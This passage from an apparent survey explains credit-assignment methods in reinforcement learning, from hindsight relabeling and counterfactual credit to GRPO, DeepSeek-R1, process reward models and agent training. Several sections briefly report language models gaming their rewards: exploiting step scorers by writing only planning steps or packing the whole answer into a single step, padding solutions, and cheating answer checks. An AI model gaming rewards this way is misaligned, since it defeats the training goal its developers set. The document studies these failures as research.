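The main experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, or lift a box into the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was at the target. The learner solved none of the tasks without relabeling, but solved all three almost perfectly with it, provided that the substitute goals were states reached later in the same run. When the reward was based on distance to the target, the learner failed every task, with or without relabeling. On a real robot, the lifting policy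 first succeeded in two of five attempts, then in all five after the researchers retrained it with small random errors in the positions it observed.

Relabeling did not remove the need for exploration. In the lifting task, half of the training runs started with the box already in the gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) started no runs this way, and hindsight replay alone always failed. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that the agent could learn without such starts if some of the targets were on the table.

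Relabeling can mislead an agent when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a button sends the agent to one of 100 rooms at random, and the agent presses it 10,000 times with randomly chosen goals. Room 7 is the goal in about 100 of these presses, and the agent gets there in one of them. But about 100 of all the presses lead to room 7, and relabeling stores a copy of each as a success with room 7 as the goal. The memory then holds about 200 presses with that goal, and half are successes, so the button appears to work 50% of the time when the true figure is 1%. The agent may therefore prefer the button to a corridor that reliably leads to room 7 in three steps.

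Relabeling also doesn't show which actions in a run mattered. If the agent takes the key and walks past the door, relabeling turns the run into a successful example of carrying the key down the corridor. The learner still has to pass credit for that success back over 100 irrelevant steps.

### How likely was the action, given the outcome?

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) compares the probability that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, π(*a* | *s*), with the probability that the agent took that action given that the return turned out to be *z*, *h*(*a* | *s*, *z*). If the second is higher, the action probably helped to bring about that return.

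The link to the advantage comes from Bayes' rule:

$$P(z \mid s) = P(z \mid s,a)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s,z)}$$

The value of the state is the average of *z* under the left-hand side, and the action value is its average under $P(z \mid s,a)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s,z)}\right) z \;\middle|\; s,a\right]$$

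The expression inside the average is the credit for a single run. In a successful run of the key-and-door task, the return is 1. Under its policy, the agent takes the key half of the time, but it takes the key in every successful run, so taking it gets a credit of (1 − 0.5/1) × 1 = 0.5. The agent chooses left tiles as often in successful runs as in others, so each corridor choice gets (1 − 0.5/0.5) × 1 = 0 and the corridor adds no noise. Failed runs have a return of 0 and give no credit. Half of the runs in which the agent takes the key succeed, so the average credit for taking it is 0.25, which is its advantage.

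The formula holds only if the action could have led to every return possible from that state. Leaving the key breaks this condition because it never leads to success. Its advantage is −0.25, but the formula always gives it a credit of 0. The agent in this example still learns to take the key, but more slowly.

In other tasks the same flaw stops the agent from learning the best policy. Suppose one action always earns 1 and another always earns 2. The action can then be inferred from the return, so *h* is 1 for whichever one the agent took. If the agent already picks the better action 90% of the time, that action gets a credit of (1 − 0.9) × 2 = 0.2, while the worse one gets (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. Training would push the agent back toward the worse action until it settled at choosing the better one two-thirds of the time.

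A second version avoids this by using later states instead of the total return. For every action the agent could have taken, it multiplies each later reward by the ratio *h*/π for the state in which the reward arrived. When the door opens, the ratio is 2 for taking the key and 0 for leaving it. A single success therefore counts in favor of taking the key and against leaving it, although the agent tried only one of them.

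### Learning the hindsight probabilities

To use either version, the agent has to learn *h*. This is an ordinary classification problem, in which a network takes a state and an outcome and predicts which action the agent took. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that this should be easier than learning a full model of the world, because there are usually far fewer actions than states. But the correct prediction changes with the policy. If the agent starts taking the key 90% of the time, it will also have taken the key in most failed runs, and a classifier trained on older runs will be wrong about them.

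In three small test problems, agents that learned the classifier alongside the policy generally did better than standard methods, but neither version was best everywhere. The state version did best when the first choice mattered and random rewards followed it. The return version did no better than a standard method there, because it had to learn the distribution of the noise. When the agent could not see which state it was in, the return version kept its advantage but the state version did not. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) lists learning these probabilities from limited data as an open problem. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) also focuses on the difficulty of estimating the ratio in practice.

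Even with exact probabilities, the return version gives an action the same credit in every run that ends with the same return, so it doesn't separate wins the action caused from wins that would have happened anyway. To separate them, the agent needs information about the luck itself.

### Subtracting the luck

Alice joins a soccer game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and wins the game. If Alice expected a 50% chance of winning, a simple learning rule would reinforce her mistakes, because the result was better than expected. Suppose instead that she takes Megan's skill into account afterwards, and that teams with Megan win 90% of their games. The win is then only slightly better than expected, and her mistakes get little credit. This correction is fair because nothing Alice did made Megan a good player.

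Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, who use this example in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the credit for an action as

$$G_t - V(s_t, \Phi_t)$$

where Φ is a summary of facts that the agent learns later in the run. They proved that this leaves the average policy update unchanged if Φ contains no information about the action, once the state is known. They also proved that the resulting advantage estimates vary no more than those with an ordinary baseline.

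In the key-and-door task, the agent's later choice at the door is such a fact, since it does not depend on the key. From the point of view of the key, it is a matter of luck. The four kinds of run are equally common, and each method gives the choice at the key the following credit:

| Run | Return minus average | Hindsight credit (return version) | Baseline that includes the door choice |
|---|---|---|---|
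| Takes the key, tries the door | +0.75 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Takes the key, walks past the door | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the key, tries the door | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Leaves the key, walks past the door | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Average credit for taking the key | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Average credit for leaving the key | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The last method no longer penalizes taking the key when the agent later walks past the door. Its estimates equal the true advantages on average, and its update for taking the key has half the variance of the simple method's.

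The agent has to find suitable facts by itself. One network reads the whole run and writes the summary, and a second uses it to predict the return. A third predicts the action from the summary, and training penalizes the first network whenever this prediction is more accurate than the policy's probabilities. Without the penalty, the summary could include whether the door opened. The predicted return would then always match the actual return, every action would get a credit of 0, and the agent would learn nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness.

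The method was tested on a version of Key-to-Door in which every apple was worth 1 point in some runs and 10 in others, while the door was always worth 1. It quickly and consistently learned to take the key and open the door, whereas a standard actor-critic agent needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of doing so. When apples were worth 1 point in every run, the actor-critic solved the task too, while both versions of hindsight credit assignment struggled. In a separate one-step task with very little noise, the new method did slightly worse than a simple one, because the summary still contained some information about the action and the agent attributed part of its own effect to chance.

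### Crediting actions for particular rewards

The state version of hindsight credit assignment can credit actions that did not matter, because a state often contains traces of what the agent did earlier. If each state in the corridor recorded all the previous left and right turns, the probability of each turn the agent took, given the final state, would be 1, and every turn would get credit for the reward.

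Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) proved in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that when every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the method becomes identical to the simple policy-gradient method and is just as noisy. The method also has trouble when later states retain only some information about earlier actions. In the Key-to-Door task, the state shows whether the agent has the key, so the method credits or blames the choice at the key for every apple the agent eats afterwards.

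Their alternative, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), measures how much an action changes the chance of a rewarding event *u*:

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{P(u \mid s,a)}{P(u \mid s)} - 1 = \frac{h(a \mid s,u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

Taking the key raises the chance of opening the door from 0.25 to 0.5, so its coefficient is +1. The coefficient is −1 for leaving the key and 0 for every corridor choice. The agent multiplies each later reward by the matching coefficient. Eating an apple is the same event whether or not the agent has the key, so the key's coefficient for apples is 0 and apple rewards don't affect the credit for taking the key.

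The event can be the size of the reward or a learned description of the object that provided it. In a simplified setting with one decision and one reward, Meulemans and colleagues proved that among descriptions that determine the reward, those that reveal less about earlier actions produce less noise. But the size alone can be too little to learn from. When they gave one kind of apple the same reward as the treasure behind the door, the version that used only the size did noticeably worse, while the one that used learned descriptions did not.

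The key and door were 100 steps apart, with apples of varying value in between. The task was small enough to compute the exact policy gradient and so measure each method's bias and variance.

| Method | Result against the exact gradient |
|---|---|
| COCOA | Low bias and low variance, with the best signal-to-noise ratio |
| Hindsight credit, state version | High variance, because the key gets credit for apples |
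| Hindsight credit, return version | Biased, even with exact hindsight probabilities |

With exact coefficients, COCOA solved the task almost immediately, as fast as a method with perfect action values. Both older hindsight methods were barely better than the simple policy-gradient method. COCOA also performed best when all the methods had to learn their estimates. As the researchers moved the door further from the key, the signal-to-noise ratio fell for the other methods but stayed steady for COCOA. This is unusually direct evidence that COCOA performed better because its updates were more accurate. However, the task was designed to isolate this problem, and its two sources of reward were easy to tell apart.

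In *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) pointed out that COCOA weighs later rewards by their coefficients but credits each action with the whole immediate reward. In a 50-step task where only the first action matters and every step except the last brings a random reward, COCOA learned slowly even with exact hindsight probabilities. They applied the same weighting to immediate rewards, which cut the variance of the updates from 5.99 to 0.11 in a one-step test.

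### Planning forward or backward

An agent can also look back by using a backward model to infer which states could have led to the present one, then updating its estimates for those states. An agent that plans with a forward model, as in Dyna, instead imagines a step and updates its estimate for the state where that step starts.

Chelu and colleagues built artificial chains of states to find out when planning backward works better than planning forward. In one, 500 starting states led to 50 middle states and then to 5 final ones. Planning backward did better, since one discovery about a final state was relevant to many earlier states. In the other, 5 starting states led to 50 and then to 500. Planning forward did better, because each early state had many possible futures and its value depended on all of them. The agent had no actions to choose in these tests, which measured only how well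 it estimated values.

A wrong backward model can also do less harm than a wrong forward model. Predicting an impossible future can spoil the estimate for a real state, whereas predicting an impossible past changes the estimate for a state that the agent will never visit. Chelu and colleagues found this advantage in a maze with random movements, although the backward model also failed when rewards were very noisy. A backward model can still do harm if it wrongly predicts that the agent could have opened the door without a key, because this raises the value of a real state that is useless. Like the hindsight classifier, a backward model has to change with the policy, because what probably came before depends on how the agent behaves.

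### Changing one action and keeping the luck

Suppose the agent in Key-to-Door takes the key and collects ten apples, each worth 10 points in that run, and ends with 101 points. To judge the key's effect, the agent could imagine a new run without the key. If the apples in the new run happen to be worth 1 point each, the total is 10, and the key seems to be worth 91 points. If the agent keeps the apples from the actual run and changes only the key, the total is 100, giving the correct difference of 1.

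Kim and colleagues train models to edit a run in this way. An ordinary world model must learn how often each kind of luck occurs, while an editing model can infer the luck from the run and needs to predict only what the action changes. They prove that editing is easier to learn when luck varies a lot and the action's effect is comparatively simple. The most direct training method needs pairs of runs with the same luck but different actions, which usually requires a simulator. Without a simulator, they take an ordinary image-generating world model, work out which random input would have produced the observed result, and run the model again with that input and a different action.

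Several causal models can fit the same data. Kim and colleagues point out that this does not bias learning, because any causal model that fits the environment gives the right policy update on average, even if it is wrong about individual runs.

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) combine this approach with Shapley values. They replace random groups of actions in a run with fresh choices from the agent's own policy, replay the run, and divide the change in return among the actions. Chance events stay the same until the new run diverges from the old one. In their main test, the first of 100 steps leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to one where a coin flip does. None of the earlier methods they examined gave the right credit on both branches. When they added heavy noise to every reward, their method learned the task more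 reliably than all the others, but without noise several simpler methods did as well or better.

A second test required up to 25 correct actions in a row, and every method started with one successful run to learn from. The paper's method was the only one that still worked when the test required more than 10 actions, but it used 16 simulated runs for each real one, so it did not save computation overall.

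### Errors in the model become errors in credit

All these methods depend on a classifier, a summary of luck, a backward model or a simulator, which the agent or its designer has to get right. Suppose a hindsight classifier estimates that 55% of the choices in successful runs were left tiles, when the true figure is 50%. Each left tile in a successful run then gets a credit of 0.09, and each right tile gets −0.11. The agent learns to prefer left tiles, and more runs will not correct this preference while the classifier's error remains.

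Kim and colleagues proved that if their model is wrong only about how often each kind of luck occurs, the error cancels out when they use the model to edit a real run. Other errors carry over into the edited run, although under suitable conditions they grow by at most a fixed factor. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) replaces the learned model with counts of how often events occur together, which makes the test easy to verify but limits it to problems small enough for a table of counts.

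Hindsight methods have had mixed results in practice. Ramesh and colleagues tested their improved version of COCOA on a game in which a paddle has to catch a falling fruit but can move only at the start. When rewards were noisy and there was a long wait after the last useful move, the improved version learned well, while a standard actor-critic agent failed almost entirely. With less noise, the actor-critic agent was better at almost every delay. On Lunar Lander, a standard test in which the agent lands a spacecraft, all the hindsight methods fell far behind, probably because each reward depends on speed, tilt and leg contact together, so the classifier can't easily tell which action produced it.

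Hindsight methods for language-model agents have the same problem. Zhang notes that knowing the outcome is not enough to separate an action's contribution from luck. The most reliable check is still to restore the earlier state and try the other action.

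## How is credit assigned when a language model reasons to an answer?

A language model can be trained on math problems with known answers using an outcome reward, which is 1 if a program finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds a token. A grade-school word problem takes a few hundred tokens, while, according to Zhang, hard competition problems take 10,000 to 30,000 or more. For those hard problems, a single pass or fail is the only feedback on tens of thousands of actions.

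### One score for the whole answer

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, gives every token in an answer the same credit. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the advantage of answer *i* depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the group's:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

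Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25, so every token in a right answer starts with an advantage of +0.75 and every token in a wrong one with −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 turns these into +1.73 and −0.58. GRPO uses the group's average in place of a critic's estimate, so it doesn't need a second network to produce one. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question's rewards.

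Right answers often contain wrong steps, and GRPO rewards those too. It still works because a harmful step is less common in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose the model starts a quarter of its answers with a certain mistake, and succeeds 10% of the time after making it and 30% of the time otherwise. Its overall success rate is 25%. Relative to that average, one in ten answers with the mistake gets +0.75 and the other nine get −0.25, which averages −0.15. This equals the mistake's advantage, 0.10 − 0.25, so over many answers the model learns to avoid it. But a mistake that the model always repairs later has an advantage of 0, so GRPO doesn't discourage it.

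The drawback is noise, as with the corridor tiles in the key-and-door task. But a long answer is less noisy than its length suggests, because the model is almost certain to pick some of the tokens. A token that the model picks with 99% probability adds only about 4% as much noise as a coin flip.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model with 671 billion parameters. This training used no worked solutions, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the required format. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first, and up to 65,536 after step 8,200.

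The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, with a marked jump when the length limit doubled. Its answers also grew longer, and it checked its work and tried alternatives more often, although the reward did not depend on these habits.

The starting model mattered a great deal. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME, because the models became repetitive as their answers got longer. Size was not the only factor, since a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialized in math reached 22.3% after similar training, compared with 7.9% for its standard version. The large base model had also seen a lot of math and code, including some answers written by OpenAI's models, so the rewards may partly have brought out abilities it already had. DeepSeek also trained the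 final product, DeepSeek-R1, on example solutions and used learned reward models for general requests, so it was not a pure test of outcome rewards.

The paper also compares GRPO with PPO, which uses a critic. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at its usual value of 0.95, but nearly as well with λ at 1, which does not favor the tokens closest to the reward. DeepSeek's researchers add that a critic's task is hard here because a model that revises its work may later contradict what it first wrote.

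They tried two finer approaches and abandoned both. The first was to reward individual steps. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether one was correct without costly human labels. The model also learned to exploit the network that scored the steps, and retraining that network complicated the process. Step scores helped pick the best of several finished answers, but their benefit during training did not justify the extra computation.

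The second attempt was Monte Carlo tree search in the style of AlphaZero. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, so the researchers limited how far the search could expand each point, and it sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a network to estimate the value of unfinished answers, and that network was hard to train. The paper gives no measurements for either attempt, and the researchers say both might still work.

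### Scoring individual steps

A network that scores each step of a solution is called a process reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a form that estimates the probability that a step is correct, given the question and the steps so far. The reward is the logarithm of that probability, so a step that is 90% likely to be correct gets −0.11, and one that is 10% likely gets −2.3.

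The scorer needs labeled steps to learn from. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of model-written solutions and released the labels as a public dataset called PRM800K. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that a scorer trained on such labels improved math performance by about 8% compared with one trained only on final answers, and estimates that this gain was equivalent to an eightfold increase in training computation. But the scorer only chose among finished answers and did not train the model that wrote them, and the labels required people who could follow the math.

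In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labels with sampling. A language model wrote eight continuations from the end of each step, and the step counted as good if at least one reached the right answer. The researchers labeled about 440,000 solutions this way, which would take about 21 million continuations at six steps per solution.

These labels measure whether a solution can still succeed, not whether the step is correct. If the model has a 10% chance of recovering from a wrong step, at least one of eight continuations succeeds 57% of the time, and the wrong step gets a good label. If the problem is hard and only 5% of continuations succeed after a correct step, all eight fail about two-thirds of the time, and the correct step gets a bad label.

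Training with the step scores still raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition math problems (MATH) and from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school math problems (GSM8K). Training with a learned score for the whole answer instead raised it to 31.3% and 81.8%, so scoring steps added only about two points on each set. The study did not test reinforcement learning with a direct check of the final answer, which DeepSeek later used.

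### Sampling the value of each step

A language model can return to any point in its answer by reading the text up to there and continuing. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses this to replace PPO's critic. At the start of the answer and after each step, the model writes nine continuations, and the share that succeed is the estimated value at that point. If three of the nine continuations starting just before a step succeed, and eight of the nine starting just after it succeed, the step's advantage is 8/9 − 3/9, or about 0.56, and every token in the step gets this credit.

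VinePPO's only reward is a check of the final answer, so the model has no learned scorer to exploit. The samples come from the current model, so the estimated chances of success reflect its current policy. These estimates are unbiased but noisy. When the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from nine samples has a standard error of 17 percentage points.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested how well PPO's critic did the same job. They estimated the true value of five possible next steps, using 256 continuations for each, and checked whether the critic ranked the best one highest. For most of training it did little better than chance, even though it explained 70% to 90% of the variation in returns, a standard measure of how well a critic predicts. A critic can score well on that measure by separating easy questions from hard ones, even if it can't identify which steps help. This may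 be why GRPO performs nearly as well without a critic.

VinePPO was more accurate than PPO and GRPO on both MATH and GSM8K. It also reached PPO's best accuracy sooner, even though each update took longer:

| Model | Time per update, relative to PPO | Reduction in updates needed | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath, 1.1 billion parameters | up to 5 times as long | 9-fold | 3-fold |
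| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion parameters | up to 2 times as long | 2.8-fold | 1.5-fold |

These problems have fairly short solutions, and the amount of extra sampling rises steeply with length. A continuation covers half of the answer on average, so assigning credit within an 8-step answer takes about as much sampling as writing 36 more answers. For a 100-step answer, it takes as much as writing 450 more. If that answer has 20,000 tokens, the model has to write about 9 million extra tokens.

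### Judging an answer by its worst step

Reinforcement learning normally adds up an agent's rewards. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that this made training collapse almost at once when the rewards came from a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. The paper's reward model, trained on PRM800K, gave high scores to steps that discussed how to approach the problem, so the language model learned to write only such steps and never solve anything.

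Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead of the sum. Each step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get nothing. With made-up scores for a failed answer, and before subtracting a baseline, the two methods compare as follows:

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum of scores | Credit from the worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses the approach | +0.9 | +1.8 | −0.6 |
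| Discusses it further | +0.9 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| Starts the calculation | +0.4 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Makes an error | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| States the result | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

When the step scores are summed, the opening discussion gets the most credit even though the answer is wrong, and adding more discussion would increase that credit. Extra steps cannot raise the credit if it is based on the worst score instead. In practice, PURE uses a smoother version of this rule that gives low scores most of the weight and leaves the rest of the training program unchanged.

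In experiments with three models, PURE performed about as well as training on checked final answers, in 30% as many training steps. It did best when Cheng and colleagues combined the step scores with a small share of checked answers, which brought one 7-billion-parameter model to an average of 53.3% on five math tests. PURE needs human labels for the scorer and computation to run it on every answer. The researchers also saw models exploit the scorer by writing the whole answer as a single step, or with no steps at all, and had to find a remedy for each.

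### Step-level credit in 2026

By the end of July 2026, Zhang had counted 56 methods of assigning credit in language-model training, 21 of them for reasoning. Most of the reasoning methods in common use assign credit to steps or longer segments. One removes each step in turn and measures how much the chance of a right answer falls, which reportedly makes training 3.4 times as efficient as GRPO. Another has the model criticize its own steps. This takes little compute, but the model may rate its own work too highly. Zhang does not rank the methods, because the experiments behind them differ too much to compare.

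Several recent papers try to score steps without step labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a scorer on final answers alone, assuming, much like PURE, that a solution is only as good as its weakest step. The scorer has to learn which step is at fault and how to score steps at the same time. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) scores the model's internal activity, because different internal processes can produce the same text and would get the same reward if only the text were scored. Its scorer has only about 46 million parameters.

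Trained scorers also transfer poorly to new kinds of problems. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites a benchmark on which they did worse outside their training data than general language models that were only prompted to judge the steps. The paper therefore uses a general-purpose model to score steps, without training it for the task.

### Is step-by-step feedback necessary?

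Supporters of process rewards point out that a final answer doesn't show where a solution went wrong, and that a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Step scores also seem to help more on harder problems. *Math-Shepherd* used a scorer to pick the best of 256 answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. Scoring steps instead of whole answers raised accuracy by 1.4 points on GSM8K and by 4.1 points on a sample of the harder MATH benchmark. PURE's results suggest that step scores can also speed up training. Some tasks also have no answer that a simple program can check, which is why DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions.

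However, DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to solve competition problems without step scores, and models have repeatedly learned to exploit such scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a scorer rewards steps for looking plausible, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Models can also cheat checks of the final answer, but a program that compares two numbers is harder to exploit than a neural network.

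The dispute confuses what feedback the learner receives with how finely it assigns credit. VinePPO assigns credit to each step using only final answers as feedback. Its success is evidence for assigning credit more finely, but not for using human step labels or learned scorers. Human step labels do add information that final answers lack, because they can mark a wrong step in a solution that ends correctly.

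Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, offer a theoretical argument against the need for step-by-step feedback. They consider *N* recorded runs of *H* steps, each with only a total reward. The learner fits a reward to each step so that the sums match the totals, then trains as if these were the real rewards. The error in a policy's estimated return is then at most on the order of

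$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. *C* is the largest factor by which the policy is more likely than the one that produced the recorded runs to reach some state and take some action there. If *C* is moderate, learning from totals takes at most a power of *H* times as many runs as learning from step rewards, although researchers had feared an exponential increase.

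This is surprising because the fitted rewards could be too high early in a run and too low later, so that the errors cancel out. A new policy might combine the steps differently, so that they no longer cancel. The proof shows that this can't happen on a large scale if many recorded runs pass through the same states. Those runs join different beginnings to different endings, so if the errors in the beginnings varied much, the fitted rewards would no longer add up to the recorded totals.

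Language models rarely meet this condition. Suppose the recorded agent in the key-and-door task steps left half of the time, and a new policy does so 60% of the time. No state records the earlier turns, so *C* is only 1.2. If every state recorded them, *C* would be 1.2<sup>100</sup>, or about 80 million, because the new policy would be that many times as likely to have stepped left on all 100 turns. A language model's state does record the earlier steps, since it contains all the text so far, so its *C* can grow in the same way. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a related method that trains on individual tokens.

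The theorem also compares a total with the step rewards that add up to it. When a program checks the final answer, the learner already knows that every token except the last has a reward of 0. A person who marks the third line of a solution as wrong provides information that these rewards don't contain. If the goal is for every line to be correct, the score is not a sum, and Ren and Xie showed that learning from the score alone can then take exponentially many runs.

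Finally, the theorem covers a fixed set of runs, while GRPO collects new answers throughout training. The similar guarantee from Chen and colleagues applies to learners that gather their own data, but it has the same coverage problem. They also found that a learner that fits the step rewards first and explores afterwards can fail no matter how many runs it collects, because it may never gather the data that would correct its mistakes.

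The theorem therefore doesn't settle the dispute for language models. DeepSeek's result is better evidence that step labels are unnecessary when a program can check the answers and the base model already solves some of the problems. But *DeepSeek-R1* reports no measured comparison with and without step labels, so the result doesn't show that they are useless.

A second theorem by Jia and colleagues is more useful in practice. They proved that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best, while action values can make a worse policy look better. Suppose a model has reached a point where 90% of continuations succeed. If each step earns its action value, ten unnecessary steps earn 9 points and a right answer earns only 1, so the model learns to pad its solutions. The advantage of each of those steps is 0. VinePPO assigns credit using advantages,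 so it avoids this problem. Math-Shepherd's labels are closer to action values, so adding them up as rewards risks teaching the model to write unnecessary steps.

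## How is credit assigned when an agent acts over hundreds of steps?

A language model that solves a math problem changes only its own text, so researchers can return to any point in the answer and let the model continue from there. An agent that calls tools, edits files or browses the web also changes things outside the text. In each turn, the model writes a response, usually some reasoning and an action such as a search query or a shell command, and the environment returns a search result, an error message or a new page. The only reward is often still a single pass or fail at the end.

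Credit then has two levels, because training has to work out which turns mattered and which tokens mattered within them. Zhang gives typical lengths for several kinds of task:

| Task | Turns per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Competition math without tools | 1 | 10,000 to 30,000 or more |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebShop (a simulated online store) | 5 to 20 | 5,000 to 30,000 |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 10 to 30 | 30,000 to 100,000 |
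| SWE-bench (fixing real problems in code) | 20 to 100 or more | 100,000 to 500,000 or more |
| OSWorld (operating a desktop computer) | 50 to 100 | 200,000 to 1,000,000 |

Turns also differ in importance much more than the steps of a proof do. A coding agent's choice of which file to edit can decide whether the run succeeds, while the wording of its closing message rarely matters. GRPO gives every token in the choice and the message the same credit. Zhang describes a failure called the echo trap, in which agents that learn from whole-run scores settle into repeating the same safe actions.

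A turn is also harder to check than a line of algebra. How useful a search query is depends on what it returns, but a search that finds nothing may still have been the best choice given what the agent knew. According to Zhang, most methods judge actions by their outcomes and don't separate poor decisions from missing information.

Testing a different action is also slower, because restoring the files, databases and browser sessions can take seconds to minutes each time. Some runs can't be replayed, for example when a live website has changed since the first visit or the agent has sent an email, which can't be undone.

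Of the 56 methods Zhang counted, 31 are for agents or for both agents and reasoning. Many avoid replaying the environment by training a critic. ArCHer, from 2024, trains a critic to estimate the value of each complete response, then uses that estimate as the reward for training the tokens inside the response. SWEET-RL gives its critic information the agent lacks, such as the correct answer, since the critic is needed only during training. Another method, CARL, trains only on the turns where the model was most uncertain, and matched full training with 72% fewer updates.

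### GLM-5.2 and learning from single runs

Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, used a critic instead of group comparisons when it trained GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, to act as an agent. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called SAO.

The reason was partly practical. GRPO compares several runs of the same task, so it can't use any of them until the slowest one ends. Agent runs vary greatly in length, so many processors would sit idle. Asynchronous training avoids this by updating the model while other runs are still in progress. But runs that finish early must still wait for the rest of their group, and by the time training uses them, the version of the model that produced them is outdated.

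SAO runs each task once and learns from the run as soon as it ends. It has no group average to compare the result with, so a critic has to supply the expected result. Hou and colleagues first train the critic on a large amount of data, then update it twice for every update of the agent. They also freeze the critic's attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different places in the text, because these had made training unstable.

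The critic estimates a value at every token the model writes, but SAO skips the text that comes from the environment. It compares the value at the end of one action directly with the value at the start of the next. It also adapts λ, the setting that controls how quickly credit fades with distance, to the length *l* of the run:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{1.5\,l}$$

With λ at its usual value of 0.95, the influence of a later surprise on an earlier token halves about every 14 tokens. With this formula and no discounting, a surprise at the end of a run has about half as much influence on the first token as on the last, however long the run is.

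The other part of SAO is a new clipping rule, which limits how much outdated runs can affect the model. For each token, the rule divides the token's probability under the current model by its probability when the model wrote it. Suppose a token in a failed run is now 20 times as likely as when it was written. PPO's standard rule lets this token count 20 times as much as usual, which can destabilize training. SAO ignores every token whose ratio falls outside a fixed range, which was 0.7 to 6 in the math experiments.

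Hou and colleagues also added the new rule to GRPO, which makes it possible to separate most of its effect from that of the critic. They tested both methods on a 30-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3 family, which could run Python code during the math problems:

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with new clipping | SAO | Clipping's share of the gain over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 84.2% | 93.5% | 97.3% | 71% |
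| BeyondAIME | 54.8% | 70.8% | 74.8% | 80% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 76.0% | 84.0% | 88.3% | 65% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 55.8% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 78% |

So most of the improvement in math came from the clipping rule. Much of its benefit probably came from keeping training stable, since plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 training steps and its scores in the table are the last ones before the collapse. With the clipping rule, GRPO kept improving, and it stayed level with SAO until about step 400.

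Switching from groups to single runs with a critic added about four points on each test, so the critic is only slightly better than a group comparison here. It matters much more when there is no group to compare against, because it makes single-run training work. When Hou and colleagues trained on single runs and replaced the critic with an average of each task's recent rewards, the AIME score was only 79.8%.

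On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the agent could take up to 300 turns. The original model solved 23.0%, GRPO with the new clipping solved 27.0%, and SAO solved 29.8%. There is no score for plain GRPO, so the effect of the clipping rule on coding is unknown. SAO beat GRPO with the new clipping by only 2.8 points, or 14 problems, and chance could explain a good part of that difference. Hou and colleagues give no comparison on GLM-5.2 itself.

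They tested whether the critic should assign a value to each token or to each whole turn. After 400 training steps, the model trained with per-token values scored 89.8% on AIME, compared with 87.3% for the better of two per-turn versions. This is some evidence that credit within a turn also matters.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, tried to reproduce the method with a 4-billion-parameter model. Z.ai has not released its pretrained critic, so they started the critic from the agent's own weights. They compared SAO with GRPO on the AIME problems of three years, once with text alone and once with a Python tool. The table gives GRPO's lead in percentage points:

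| Training step | Text only | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +9.9 | +6.0 |
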